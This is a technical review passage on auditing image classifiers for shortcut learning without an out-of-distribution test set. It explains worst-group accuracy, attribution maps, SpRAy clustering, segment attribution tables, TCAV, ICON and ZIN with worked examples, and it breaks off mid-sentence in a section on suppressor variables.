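# Finding a model's reliance on shortcuts without an out-of-distribution test set: explanation-based audits and their limits

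## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set does not show it

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "car". Developers give a learning algorithm many labelled pictures, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. To check the result, they count how many pictures the model gets right in a random set of labelled pictures held out from training. This held-out test measures how well the model does on new pictures of the same kind, but not how it arrives at its answers. A picture usually contains several things that go with its label. Cows, for example, mostly stand on grass, so a model that detects grass will do well on most photographs of cows but fail when the cow is on a beach.

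*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such cases under one name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data from the training distribution but fails once conditions change. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore fit the data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. An ordinary test set cannot distinguish these rules because all three give the same answers on it. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions.

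A shortcut cue is the input feature that a shortcut uses. A core feature is one that should decide the label according to domain knowledge, here the shape. The pictures alone don't show which is which. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) state in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that judging a feature spurious takes domain expertise. For example, a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but only someone who knows what the tag is can recognize that.

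Other research communities use different terms for shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' faces. In their best-known case, a classifier recognized horses mainly by a photographer's source tag, which appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 images. Work on robustness across subpopulations uses the term "spurious correlations". Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, argue that all these terms describe one problem, but they place the spurious correlation in the data and say a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on it. They also distinguish correlations that come from careless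 sampling, like the source tag, from those that exist in the world, like the water behind most waterbirds. Better data collection would remove the tag, but a faithful sample of bird photographs would still show most waterbirds against water. Making models larger does not help much either, since *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that even foundation models with billions of parameters remain vulnerable.

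### A worked example

Suppose a developer holds out 1,000 images, 500 of class A and 500 of class B, and a watermark appears on nearly all of class B and almost none of class A. A group consists of the examples that share both a class and the presence or absence of the cue, so there are four groups here. The proportions below match those that Delzer and Bender (2026) built into several datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Suppose also that one model uses only the watermark, while another uses only the core feature and misclassifies every tenth image.

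| | Images | Watermark-only model | Core-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, no watermark | 490 | 490 correct | 441 correct |
| Class A, watermark | 10 | 0 correct | 9 correct |
| Class B, no watermark | 10 | 0 correct | 9 correct |
| Class B, watermark | 490 | 490 correct | 441 correct |
| Overall accuracy | | 98% | 90% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

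Overall accuracy counts every image equally, so the 980 images on which the watermark gives the right answer outweigh the 20 counterexamples, the images in which it points to the wrong class. Average group accuracy gives the four groups equal weight, so it is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. Overall accuracy on a test set with 250 images per group would also be 50%, the same as random guessing. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies. Comparing the columns shows that a developer who picks the model with the higher held-out accuracy will pick the one that has learned nothing about the classes.

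Real models are less extreme, though the gap is still large. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds so that the background usually matched the bird type. A standard network reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the label was hair colour and the cue was gender, and the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

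Group labels expose the problem when someone has recorded the cue for each image. The other way to expose it is to use an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, in which the relation between cue and label differs from the one in training. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, as such a test set. They trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data,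 and a network could recognise the source of more than 99.9% of the scans from either site.

Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so the external figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), and hospitals differ in many ways besides prevalence. A controlled comparison in the same study is more convincing. Zech and colleagues drew training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two sources. When the rates were equal, the model did as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. When they differed tenfold, its internal score rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

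### Why the revealing test is often missing

Both remedies can miss a shortcut that the auditor does not suspect. She can label groups only by cues she has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has no idea that it relies on a hospital tag, so she cannot sort her images by that tag. An OOD test set exposes only the correlations that it breaks. In the star-and-moon example, randomising the sizes in the test set makes pixel counting fail, but the location rule still works.

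Even when the cue is known, there may be too few counterexamples to measure whether the model relies on it. Delzer and Bender's small datasets each had 1,000 images for training and validation together. The validation set took 200 of these and had only two images in each minority group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100%. Validation images also usually come from the same source as the training images and carry the same correlation, so the developer tunes and selects the model on data where using the shortcut improves accuracy.

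Collecting data elsewhere takes money and cooperation, and many studies do without it. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found a test on independent data in 40 of 213 studies, and most of those 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a later edition of the one used for training. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found such a test in two of 61 studies, but *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* counted external validation in 75.8% of its studies. Results by group are scarce even for products on the market. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 505 devices with a reported clinical study and found data by sex for 28.7% and by age for 23.2%. Hospitals record sex and age anyway, but hardly anyone records whether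 a scan has a metal token in the corner. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, treat access to an out-of-distribution test set as unrealistic in many practical settings and look for evidence in explanations of the model's predictions instead.

### Explanations that an auditor can use

An attribution map scores how much each part of one input contributed to one prediction, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap. Some methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, starts with the output score and distributes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the layer above, and the total stays constant, so the pixel scores sum to the output, f(x) = R₁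 + R₂ + … + R_d. Delzer and Bender show such maps for a network that learned to recognise smiles from faces with a watermark, which was bolder on most of the smiling faces. The maps highlight the watermark, and on some faces they barely highlight the mouth. A map shows where the evidence is but not which property of that area matters, so a colour cast over the whole picture is hard to detect. Each map also covers only one prediction, so some auditors cluster many maps by similarity.

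To compute a concept score, an auditor first chooses a concept, such as "watermark" or "stripes". The auditor then gathers images with and without the concept, records their activations at an inner layer of the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to the dividing plane is the concept activation vector. For an image with activations a, the sensitivity is the dot product ∇f(a) · v, where f(a) is the score that the rest of the network computes for the class. If the sensitivity is positive, a small step in the direction of the concept raises the class score. Because the method works on inner activations, it can test for a texture or tint that has no specific location in the image, but it can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

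An auditor can trace a prediction to the data behind it by ranking training examples by their influence. The usual tool is influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the model's loss on one test example. If the top-ranked images for a knee X-ray with a hospital tag share the tag and little else, the model may be relying on the tag. The auditor has to notice what the images have in common, and Adebayo and colleagues advise using a test image that contains the suspected cue.

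To make a counterfactual image, a generator changes the input as little as possible until the prediction flips. The auditor then looks at what changed. For the smile classifier, one of Delzer and Bender's counterfactuals bends the mouth into a smile, which suggests that the classifier uses the right feature. Another leaves the mouth alone and darkens the watermark, a sign that the classifier also relies on the watermark. Faint noise that means nothing to a human viewer can also flip a neural network's prediction, so the generator must keep its output close to real images. Recent methods use image-generating diffusion models for this.

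### The intervention test

An explanation suggests that a model may rely on a cue. An intervention test checks this by adding, removing or altering the cue in the input and measuring how the prediction changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, and the classifier's score for "horse" dropped markedly. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

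Adebayo and colleagues turned the pasting version into a number, the spurious score. For a cue c that accompanies class j, it is

SC = P( model predicts j for x with c added | model does not predict j for x ),

with x ranging over inputs that lack the cue. The watermark-only model of the worked example has a score of 1. In their experiments they counted a model as reliant on a cue above 0.85, and as normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tried.

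One can also remove the core feature and test the model on what remains. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a network trained on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest that still scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Haynes and colleagues in which some COVID-19 classifiers did just as well on chest X-rays after the researchers covered the lungs.

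These tests are attractive because they need no new labelled data, but they need a known cue and a clean way to edit it. It is easy to cut out a tag, but not the traces that a scanner or a patient's age leaves in an image. A clumsy edit can shift the prediction simply because the edited image no longer resembles anything in the training set.

### Three questions to keep apart

The dataset alone is enough to tell whether the cue is present, but not whether a model trained on those data will rely on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained neural network on the same horse pictures, and its output stayed virtually unchanged when they removed the tag.

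A model can encode a cue without using it, so finding the cue inside the network does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) trained chest X-ray models on data in which age and diagnosis were either balanced or strongly correlated. They then compared models from which a patient's age could be predicted equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on correlated data. Poor accuracy on a group does not prove that a model uses a shortcut either. In a skin-disease model that recognised acne less reliably in older patients, Brown and colleagues varied how much age information the network encoded and found no systematic effect on the disparity.

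Brown and colleagues point out that a model might serve patients worse if it ignored sex or skin colour, because breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. Researchers also disagree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the reasons given in 287 papers. Failure to generalise came up in 44% of them, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28% and unlikeness to human judgement in 18%, with some papers giving several reasons. These reasons can conflict, as they do for the pneumonia model. Knowing the hospital improved its predictions within the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, so a developer who cared only about those two might keep the cue. A radiologist could still object that the hospital is no sign of disease. No explanation of the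 model can settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on knowledge from outside the model and its data.

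## How explanations are summarised across a class

An attribution map explains one prediction, but an auditor wants to know how the model treats a whole class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, give the example of two cat photographs whose maps differ in how brightly they mark the ears. These two maps don't show how much ears matter for the class "cat". To find out, the auditor would have to look at many more maps and somehow combine what they show.

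An auditor needs to inspect many more maps when the cue is rare. As Delzer and Bender point out, a map can look valid because the image does not contain the cue. If 20% of the images in a class contain it, ten randomly chosen maps will all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If only 2% contain it, ten maps will miss it 82% of the time, and the auditor must inspect about 150 maps for a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once. The auditor may also fail to notice the cue in a map that shows it. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and overlooked that their neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edge of the picture. They noticed this only after a clustering algorithm grouped those maps separately.

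Auditors combine the explanation maps of a class into a summary. Any summary discards some information, and auditors can miss cues that depend on it. Existing methods combine the evidence by pixel position, similarity of whole maps, named region or concept.

### Averaging by pixel position

The simplest summary is the mean of all maps, taken separately at each position. If R_p(x_i) is the relevance of position p in image x_i, the class average over n images is

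R̄_p = (1/n) Σ_i R_p(x_i).

The maps need a common shape before they can be averaged across a class, so Lapuschkin and colleagues normalised their aspect ratios. They compared their neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that describes an image by statistics of small patches. For the class "boat", the Fisher vector model's average map showed positive relevance along the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is, while the network's showed it around the centre, where the boats are.

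Averaging works here because water stays at the bottom. Suppose instead that an auditor has 100 images of a class and 20 of them carry a small tag, five in each corner. Wherever the tag appears, its pixels have a saliency of 0.8 (saliency is another name for an attribution score), and the corners otherwise have a saliency of zero. The mean at the tag's position in any one corner is then

(5 × 0.8 + 95 × 0) / 100 = 0.04.

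If the object sits in the middle of every picture with a saliency of 0.2, the centre of the average map will be five times as bright as any corner. The auditor would probably conclude that the model relies on the object, even though the tag is four times as salient as the object in the 20 tagged images.

Averaging explanation maps across a class also blurs core features. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a classifier may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow, while the average map highlights only the centre of the image.

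One way around the problem is to pool over regions instead of positions. PASCAL VOC comes with a bounding box around each object, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes to compute

μ = (mean positive relevance per pixel outside the box) / (mean positive relevance per pixel inside the box),

where both means cover only pixels with positive relevance. They then averaged μ over the images of a class. A large value indicates that the model relies mainly on the surroundings, wherever in the picture the evidence lies. The ratio does not show what that evidence is, so water, a fence and a tag all look the same.

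### Clustering whole maps: SpRAy

Lapuschkin and colleagues' spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the maps before anyone looks at them. If a model recognises some members of a class by the object and others by a tag, the two sets of maps should differ, and a clustering algorithm may be able to separate them.

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class, usually with layer-wise relevance propagation.
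2. Bring the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance within the cells of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a graph in which each map is a node. Set w_ij = 1 if map i is among the k nearest neighbours of map j or the other way round, and w_ij = 0 otherwise. Lapuschkin and colleagues used k = log n for n maps.
4. Count the links of each node, d_i = Σ_j w_ij, put these counts on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the graph Laplacian L = D − W.
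5. Compute the eigenvalues of L in ascending order, with their eigenvectors, and look for a sudden jump between neighbouring eigenvalues.
6. Write the first m eigenvectors side by side as columns. Row i of the resulting table is a short description of map i, and a standard algorithm such as k-means can cluster these rows.
7. Inspect a few images and maps from each cluster and decide what they have in common.

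The Laplacian is useful because of an identity that holds for any list of numbers f_1, …, f_n, one for each map:

fᵀLf = ½ Σ_ij w_ij (f_i − f_j)².

The right-hand side is zero only if all linked maps have the same number. If the graph has three unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own constant, so L has three eigenvalues equal to zero. In real data, a few stray links usually connect the pieces, and the clusters' eigenvalues lie slightly above zero. The number of eigenvalues before the next large jump, called the eigengap, suggests how many clusters there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L to compare classes with different numbers of images.

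Many details of the method can vary. Delzer and Bender describe a variant that replaces the graph's edge weights of 1 with graded similarities, s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), where h_i is map i and a larger σ widens the neighbourhood. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) present three programs that compute the maps, cluster them and display the clusters for inspection, with a choice of several distance measures and clustering algorithms. They treat a small, dense cluster as a possible sign of a shortcut, but it can also be a harmless subtype of the class, so a person still has to inspect it.

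SpRAy handles the moving tag better than the pixel average does, but it can split one shortcut into several clusters. If each map is reduced to its four corner cells and the maps are otherwise alike, a map with the tag at the top left is (0.8, 0, 0, 0), one with the tag at the top right is (0, 0.8, 0, 0), and an untagged map is (0, 0, 0, 0). The distance between the two tagged maps is √(0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 1.13, but each is only 0.8 away from the untagged map. Because tagged maps from different corners are less similar to each other than to untagged maps, the algorithm will tend to produce four groups of five instead of one group of 20. Hinns and Martens make this criticism in general terms, and the horse tag did appear as two clusters, one for portrait and one for landscape pictures.

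When the tag appears in different corners, the maps split into smaller groups, which are harder to isolate. If k, the number of neighbours per map, is set to the natural logarithm of the number of maps, 100 maps give k ≈ 4.6. With four neighbours each, five maps with the tag in the same corner can link only to each other and form a separate piece of the graph. Three such maps could not, because each would need at least two neighbours from outside the group.

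Averaging becomes useful again once the explanations are grouped. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) analyses brain scans this way, with a mean heatmap for each cluster instead of one for the class. In the tag example, the mean map of a top-left cluster would show the full 0.8 in that corner.

#### The choice of layer

An auditor can also cluster relevance scores from an inner layer of the network. Suppose the pictures of a class have both a grainy background texture and a yellow cast. Both cues cover the same area, so the pixel maps may look the same whether a model uses the texture or the colour. Delzer and Bender explain that deeper layers often represent such properties in separate channels (a channel is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions). The relevance then goes to different channels depending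 on which cue the model uses, so SpRAy can separate cases that look identical in a heatmap. Using an inner layer could also help with the moving tag. If a channel responds to the tag, summing its relevance over all positions gives the same total whichever corner the tag is in.

Relevance at a deep layer does not make a readable heatmap, so the auditor has to work out what a cluster means mainly from the images in it. She also cannot know which layer separates a cue she has not yet discovered, so she may have to repeat the analysis at several layers.

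#### Many classes

With 20 classes, one person can compare the eigenvalues by eye. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated the comparison. They cluster the maps of each class in several ways and give each clustering C a separability score R(C), which is high when the clusters lie far apart relative to their internal spread. The score of the class is the mean over all its clusterings,

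τ = (1/|K|) Σ_{C ∈ K} R(C),

where K is the set of clusterings. The auditor starts with the classes that have the highest τ. This saves labour, but a model that uses the same shortcut for nearly every image of a class may produce one uniform cluster and a low τ.

### Segment attribution tables

A segment attribution table groups the evidence by what each region is, rather than where it is. In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) had already computed the mean saliency inside the mask of one artefact and aggregated it over a validation set. Hinns and Martens object that such a number means little alone. A saliency of 15 for ink marks on skin photographs is informative only when compared with the saliency of the lesion, or of the same marks in another model. Their tables therefore cover many regions, with a row for each.

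1. Compute an attribution map A for each image with any method that produces a heatmap.
2. Divide the image into named regions. Hinns and Martens used DINO-X, a segmentation model that finds whatever objects the user names. For the classes they took from ImageNet, they asked ChatGPT for twelve telling regions per class, such as the eyes of a Chihuahua, and edited the lists by hand. They widened each mask by two pixels because the masks were often too tight and saliency tends to peak at edges.
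3. Compute the mean saliency of each region. For a region with mask M_i, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and Z_i pixels, it is ā_i = (1/Z_i) Σ_{x,y} M_i(x,y) A(x,y). Take the absolute value and rank the regions within the image.
4. Collect all rows with the same name and average them across the images.

In the last step, relative aggregation leaves out images without the region, so the "tag" row in the running example is 20 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.8. Absolute aggregation instead counts those images as zero, which gives 20 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.16. Both figures are well above the pixel average of 0.04 because the four corners now contribute to one row.

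Ranks differ more between the two kinds of aggregation. Suppose that the segmenter finds the same eleven other regions in every image, in the same order of saliency, and that the tag appears in 20 of 100 images and ranks first in each of them. Hinns and Martens give a missing region the rank after the last one found, here 12. The tag's mean rank is then (20 × 1 + 80 × 12) / 100 = 9.8, which puts it tenth of twelve. Under relative aggregation it is first. But relative aggregation can also rank a region first when the segmenter found it only once, perhaps by mistake, so Hinns and Martens print the number of images beside each region's name.

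The formula takes the absolute value after averaging, so a region that is half +0.4 and half −0.4 scores zero. Hinns and Martens chose this order so that regions with consistent evidence rank above noisy ones. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a high score may mean that the region counts against the class. Dividing by area favours small regions. A tag of 100 pixels with a mean of 0.8 has a total saliency of 80, while a background of 10,000 pixels with a mean of 0.1 has a total of 1,000. The tag ranks higher, although the background contributes more to the prediction. The tables also record total attribution and mask size, so an auditor can check for this.

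#### What a segment table loses

A colour cast, blur or compression noise affects the whole picture and has no outline, so its saliency is attributed to the regions it covers. If a model recognises a class by a yellow tint, the table may show high values for "sky" and "wall", and an auditor could easily conclude that the model relies on the setting. If the saliency falls on the object instead, the auditor may conclude that the model works as intended.

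Cues inside the object cause a similar error. Suppose a dog classifier uses the reflection of a studio lamp in the dogs' eyes. The table will have a high value for "eyes", which looks like a core feature. A finer segmentation with a row for "reflection" would help, but someone would first have to think of adding that row.

This dependence on names is probably the most serious limit for an audit of unknown shortcuts. Hinns and Martens replaced the prompt "neck" with "watermark" in a test with watermarks they had planted themselves. An auditor who does not know about the watermark may leave it off her list, and the table will then have no row for it. Running the segmenter without prompts removes the need for a list, but the segmenter then determines the regions. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that wrong labels, undetected objects and unsuitable granularity make the tables less useful, and that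 good prompts require expert oversight. Comparing the total saliency inside all masks with that of the whole image would be a partial safeguard, because a large remainder would show that something outside the named regions matters.

### Concept scores for a class

Concept scores need no mask, so they can cover some of the cues that a segment table loses. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, turns the sensitivity ∇f(a) · v from the previous section into a score for a whole class. The score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

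TCAV = (number of images in the class with ∇f(a) · v > 0) / (number of images in the class).

Kim and colleagues obtained results with about 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so they retrain the vector against different random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. The test guards against meaningless vectors but does not measure how strong the effect is. The score counts only signs, so a tiny positive sensitivity in every image still gives a score of 1.

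For the moving tag, the auditor would collect about 30 images with tags in different corners. The sensitivity measures how a step towards the tag would change the model's output, so it can be positive even for an image without a tag. A model that relies on the tag could therefore score close to 1 even though only 20 of the 100 images contain it, so this method may detect a tag that is too rare to show up in an average map. Because the auditor must already suspect the tag, Anders, Weber and colleagues first use SpRAy to find a candidate and then test the model's sensitivity to it with a concept vector.

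#### Why correlated concepts cause trouble

Shortcut cues accompany the label by definition, which makes concept vectors unreliable. If most tagged pictures show horses and most untagged ones do not, the vector will point partly towards "horse". Delzer and Bender advise taking the images with and without the cue from the same class. They also describe an alternative vector, v = Cov(a, q) / Var(q), where a is the activations and q is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise. It points in the direction in which the activations change with the cue, and is less sensitive to noise than a classifier's weights.

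These remedies still treat one concept at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that this is the basic mistake. Researchers often test whether a layer contains a concept with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. If a brain-scan classifier relies on sex, and income correlates with sex, a probe can also predict income, so income looks important even though the classifier does not use it.

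#### Testing many concepts jointly

Rane and colleagues' method measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the label. It uses a whole set of annotated images, the auditing dataset, rather than one class. Let H contain the layer's activations, with a row for each image, and let C′ contain the concept annotations and the correct label, all rescaled to the same spread.

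The first step is partial least squares, which looks for a weighted combination of neurons, Hu, and a weighted combination of concepts, C′v, that vary together as strongly as possible:

maximise Cov(Hu, C′v) with ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ = 1.

The method then subtracts this pair from the data and finds the next one, stopping when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between H and C′.

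The second step divides the variance of each Hu among the original concepts. It adds the concepts to a regression in order, starting with the one that has the largest squared weight in v, and assigns each the variance it explains beyond the earlier ones. Suppose that the tag alone explains 50% of the variance, the label alone 40%, and both together 55%. If the tag is added first, it receives 50% and the label 5%. If the label is added first, it receives 40% and the tag 15%. The overlap of 35 percentage points goes to whichever comes first, and no calculation on these data can show which one it belongs to. Rane and colleagues call their ordering rule a convention, chosen to avoid false alarms. The more closely tag and label coincide in the auditing data, the more the result depends on this rule.

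Finally, the method adds up the credits of each concept over all pairs, weighted by how much each pair contributes to the layer. The results satisfy

Σ_k Imp(c_k) + σ² = 1,

where Imp(c_k) is the share of the layer's variance credited to concept k and σ² is the share that remains unexplained. In a model that predicts age from brain scans, age accounted for about 77% of the variance of the output and 22% remained unexplained by age and 30 other concepts. A large remainder can mean that a concept is missing from the list or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a nonlinear way. The method cannot distinguish these possibilities.

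Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images for which they could compute the true importance of every concept by intervention. They measured error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong). In the last hidden layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the single output value, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15. The comparison favours ICON somewhat, because the true importance was itself a share of variance, while probes and TCAV use other scales.

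In a more convincing test, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier without any images that showed a microscope lens, so it could not have learned to use the lens as a shortcut. They then audited it on images in which the lens was correlated with melanoma, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% importance in the last two layers at every correlation. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and this figure rose with the correlation.

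Comparing layers helps to separate a cue that a model merely encodes from one that it may use. This classifier was trained without the lens, while a second one was trained on images that showed it in 40% of melanoma cases. The early layers of both encoded the lens. In later layers, it disappeared from the first classifier but kept a large share up to the output in the second. ICON is still observational, though, and Rane and colleagues advise confirming its findings with targeted tests.

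### What each procedure needs

| Procedure | Concept list | Segmenter | Examples | Human judgement | Cues it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel average | No | No | Images of the class, without annotation | Recognising what lies at the bright positions | Cues that stay in one place |
| SpRAy | No | No | Images of the class, with enough that contain the cue to form a cluster | Choosing layer and settings; finding what a cluster has in common | Unsuspected cues with a steady position; diffuse or overlapping cues at a suitable inner layer |
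| Segment attribution table | Names of regions | Yes | About 100 images per class in the ImageNet demonstration | Choosing names; checking masks; deciding which regions are core features | Moving or rare cues that have an outline and a name |
| TCAV | One concept at a time | No | About 30 images of the concept, random images for contrast, and images of the class | Suspecting the cue; choosing pictures that isolate it | Suspected cues, including textures and tints |
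| ICON | Many concepts and the label | No | About 250 images or more, annotated for every concept | Compiling the list; interpreting the unexplained share | Listed cues that a layer encodes linearly, even when they correlate with each other |

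## What can be inferred without data that break the correlation

Every procedure in the table above relies on a person to decide whether a feature ought to influence the label. Statistical analysis of the training images and labels alone cannot replace that judgment, because the same data can arise whether or not the feature ought to influence the label.

### Two worlds, one dataset

Suppose that every photograph shows one of two objects in front of one of two backgrounds and carries one of two labels, which are equally common. In world 1, annotators look at the object and choose the wrong label in 25% of cases. They ignore the background, but it still matches the label in 85% of the photographs. In world 2, annotators look at the background and make errors in 15% of cases, while the object matches the label in 75%. If the mismatches of object and background are independent of each other,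 the two worlds produce these proportions:

| Object matches label | Background matches label | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% | 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% |
| No | No | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% | 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% |

A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same model, and any explanation of that model is also the same. Yet the background is a shortcut in world 1 and the core feature in world 2.

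In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) used these proportions to build both worlds from handwritten digits, with shape in place of the object and colour in place of the background. They then tested several training methods on images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 14.5% accuracy when shape defined the label and 80.1% when colour did. EIIL, which uses a first, biased model to guess groups in the data, reached 67.2% when shape defined the label and 17.8% when colour did. Each method tends to rely on one kind of feature, and whether that helps depends on which feature defines the label.

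The example generalizes. Lin and colleagues call the direct causes of the label its invariant features, because their relation to the label stays the same when other conditions change. They prove that for any distribution of inputs and labels that involves spurious features, another process could have generated the same distribution with different invariant features, at least one of which is spurious under the original process.

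Whether a feature is spurious sometimes depends only on what the developer wants. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if someone used the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds to classify habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird spurious. Auditors therefore need domain knowledge to call a feature spurious. They can still establish whether the model uses the background, since that doesn't depend on the developer's goal.

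### Information that separates the worlds

Suppose half of the photographs come from one site and half from another. In world 1, the object matches the label in 75% of cases at both sites, while the background matches it in 80% at the first site and 90% at the second. In world 2, the background matches the label in 85% of cases at both sites, while the object matches it in 80% at the first and 70% at the second. The pooled data are still identical, but knowing each photograph's site is enough to tell the worlds apart. In the digit experiment, Lin and colleagues gave this kind of information to invariant risk minimisation, a training method designed to find features with the same relation to the label everywhere. It reached 66.4% accuracy when shape defined the label and 84.7% when colour did.

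ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, does not need a ready-made division into sites. It needs an additional variable Z for each image, such as a date or location, and learns a way ρ(Z) of splitting the data that exposes unstable features. Two conditions must hold. With H(Y | X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once X is known, they are

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every split ρ, and

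H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C > 0 for at least one split ρ,

where X_v is the set of invariant features, X_s is any single spurious feature and C is a constant. In world 1, the object leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty whether or not the site is known. The background leaves 0.610 bits in the pooled data and 0.595 on average within the sites. The difference is small but enough to identify the background as unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the right features if both conditions hold and can fail if either does not.

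The auditor cannot create Z from the images and labels themselves, because a split based on the label breaks the first condition. She also needs to know something about how Z relates to the label. When Lin and colleagues trained models on satellite data from other continents to predict land cover in Africa, accuracy rose from 58.3% with ordinary training to 66.1% with location as Z, but only to 62.5% with climate, which helps to predict land cover. In a smile-recognition task where gender was the cue, ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in its worst test setting. ZIN did no better with one facial attribute as Z but reached 67.3% with seven. The method cannot help with a cue that accompanies the label equally reliably at every site and in every year. A hospital tag could well be such a cue if all the hospitals in the dataset use it in the same way.

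### Suppressor variables

Suppose the auditor knows from domain knowledge that a feature should not matter. She still has to show that the model relies on it as a shortcut, and a high attribution does not prove this. Let the label y be −1 or 1, and let d be a disturbance that is independent of y, such as the brightness of the light. The model receives two features:

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, so that y = x₁ − x₂.

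If y = 1 and d = 3, the model receives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3 and computes 4 − 3 = 1. To remove the disturbance, it must give x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁. Yet x₂ alone predicts the label no better than chance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explanation methods do in a more general version, in which the noise in the two features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

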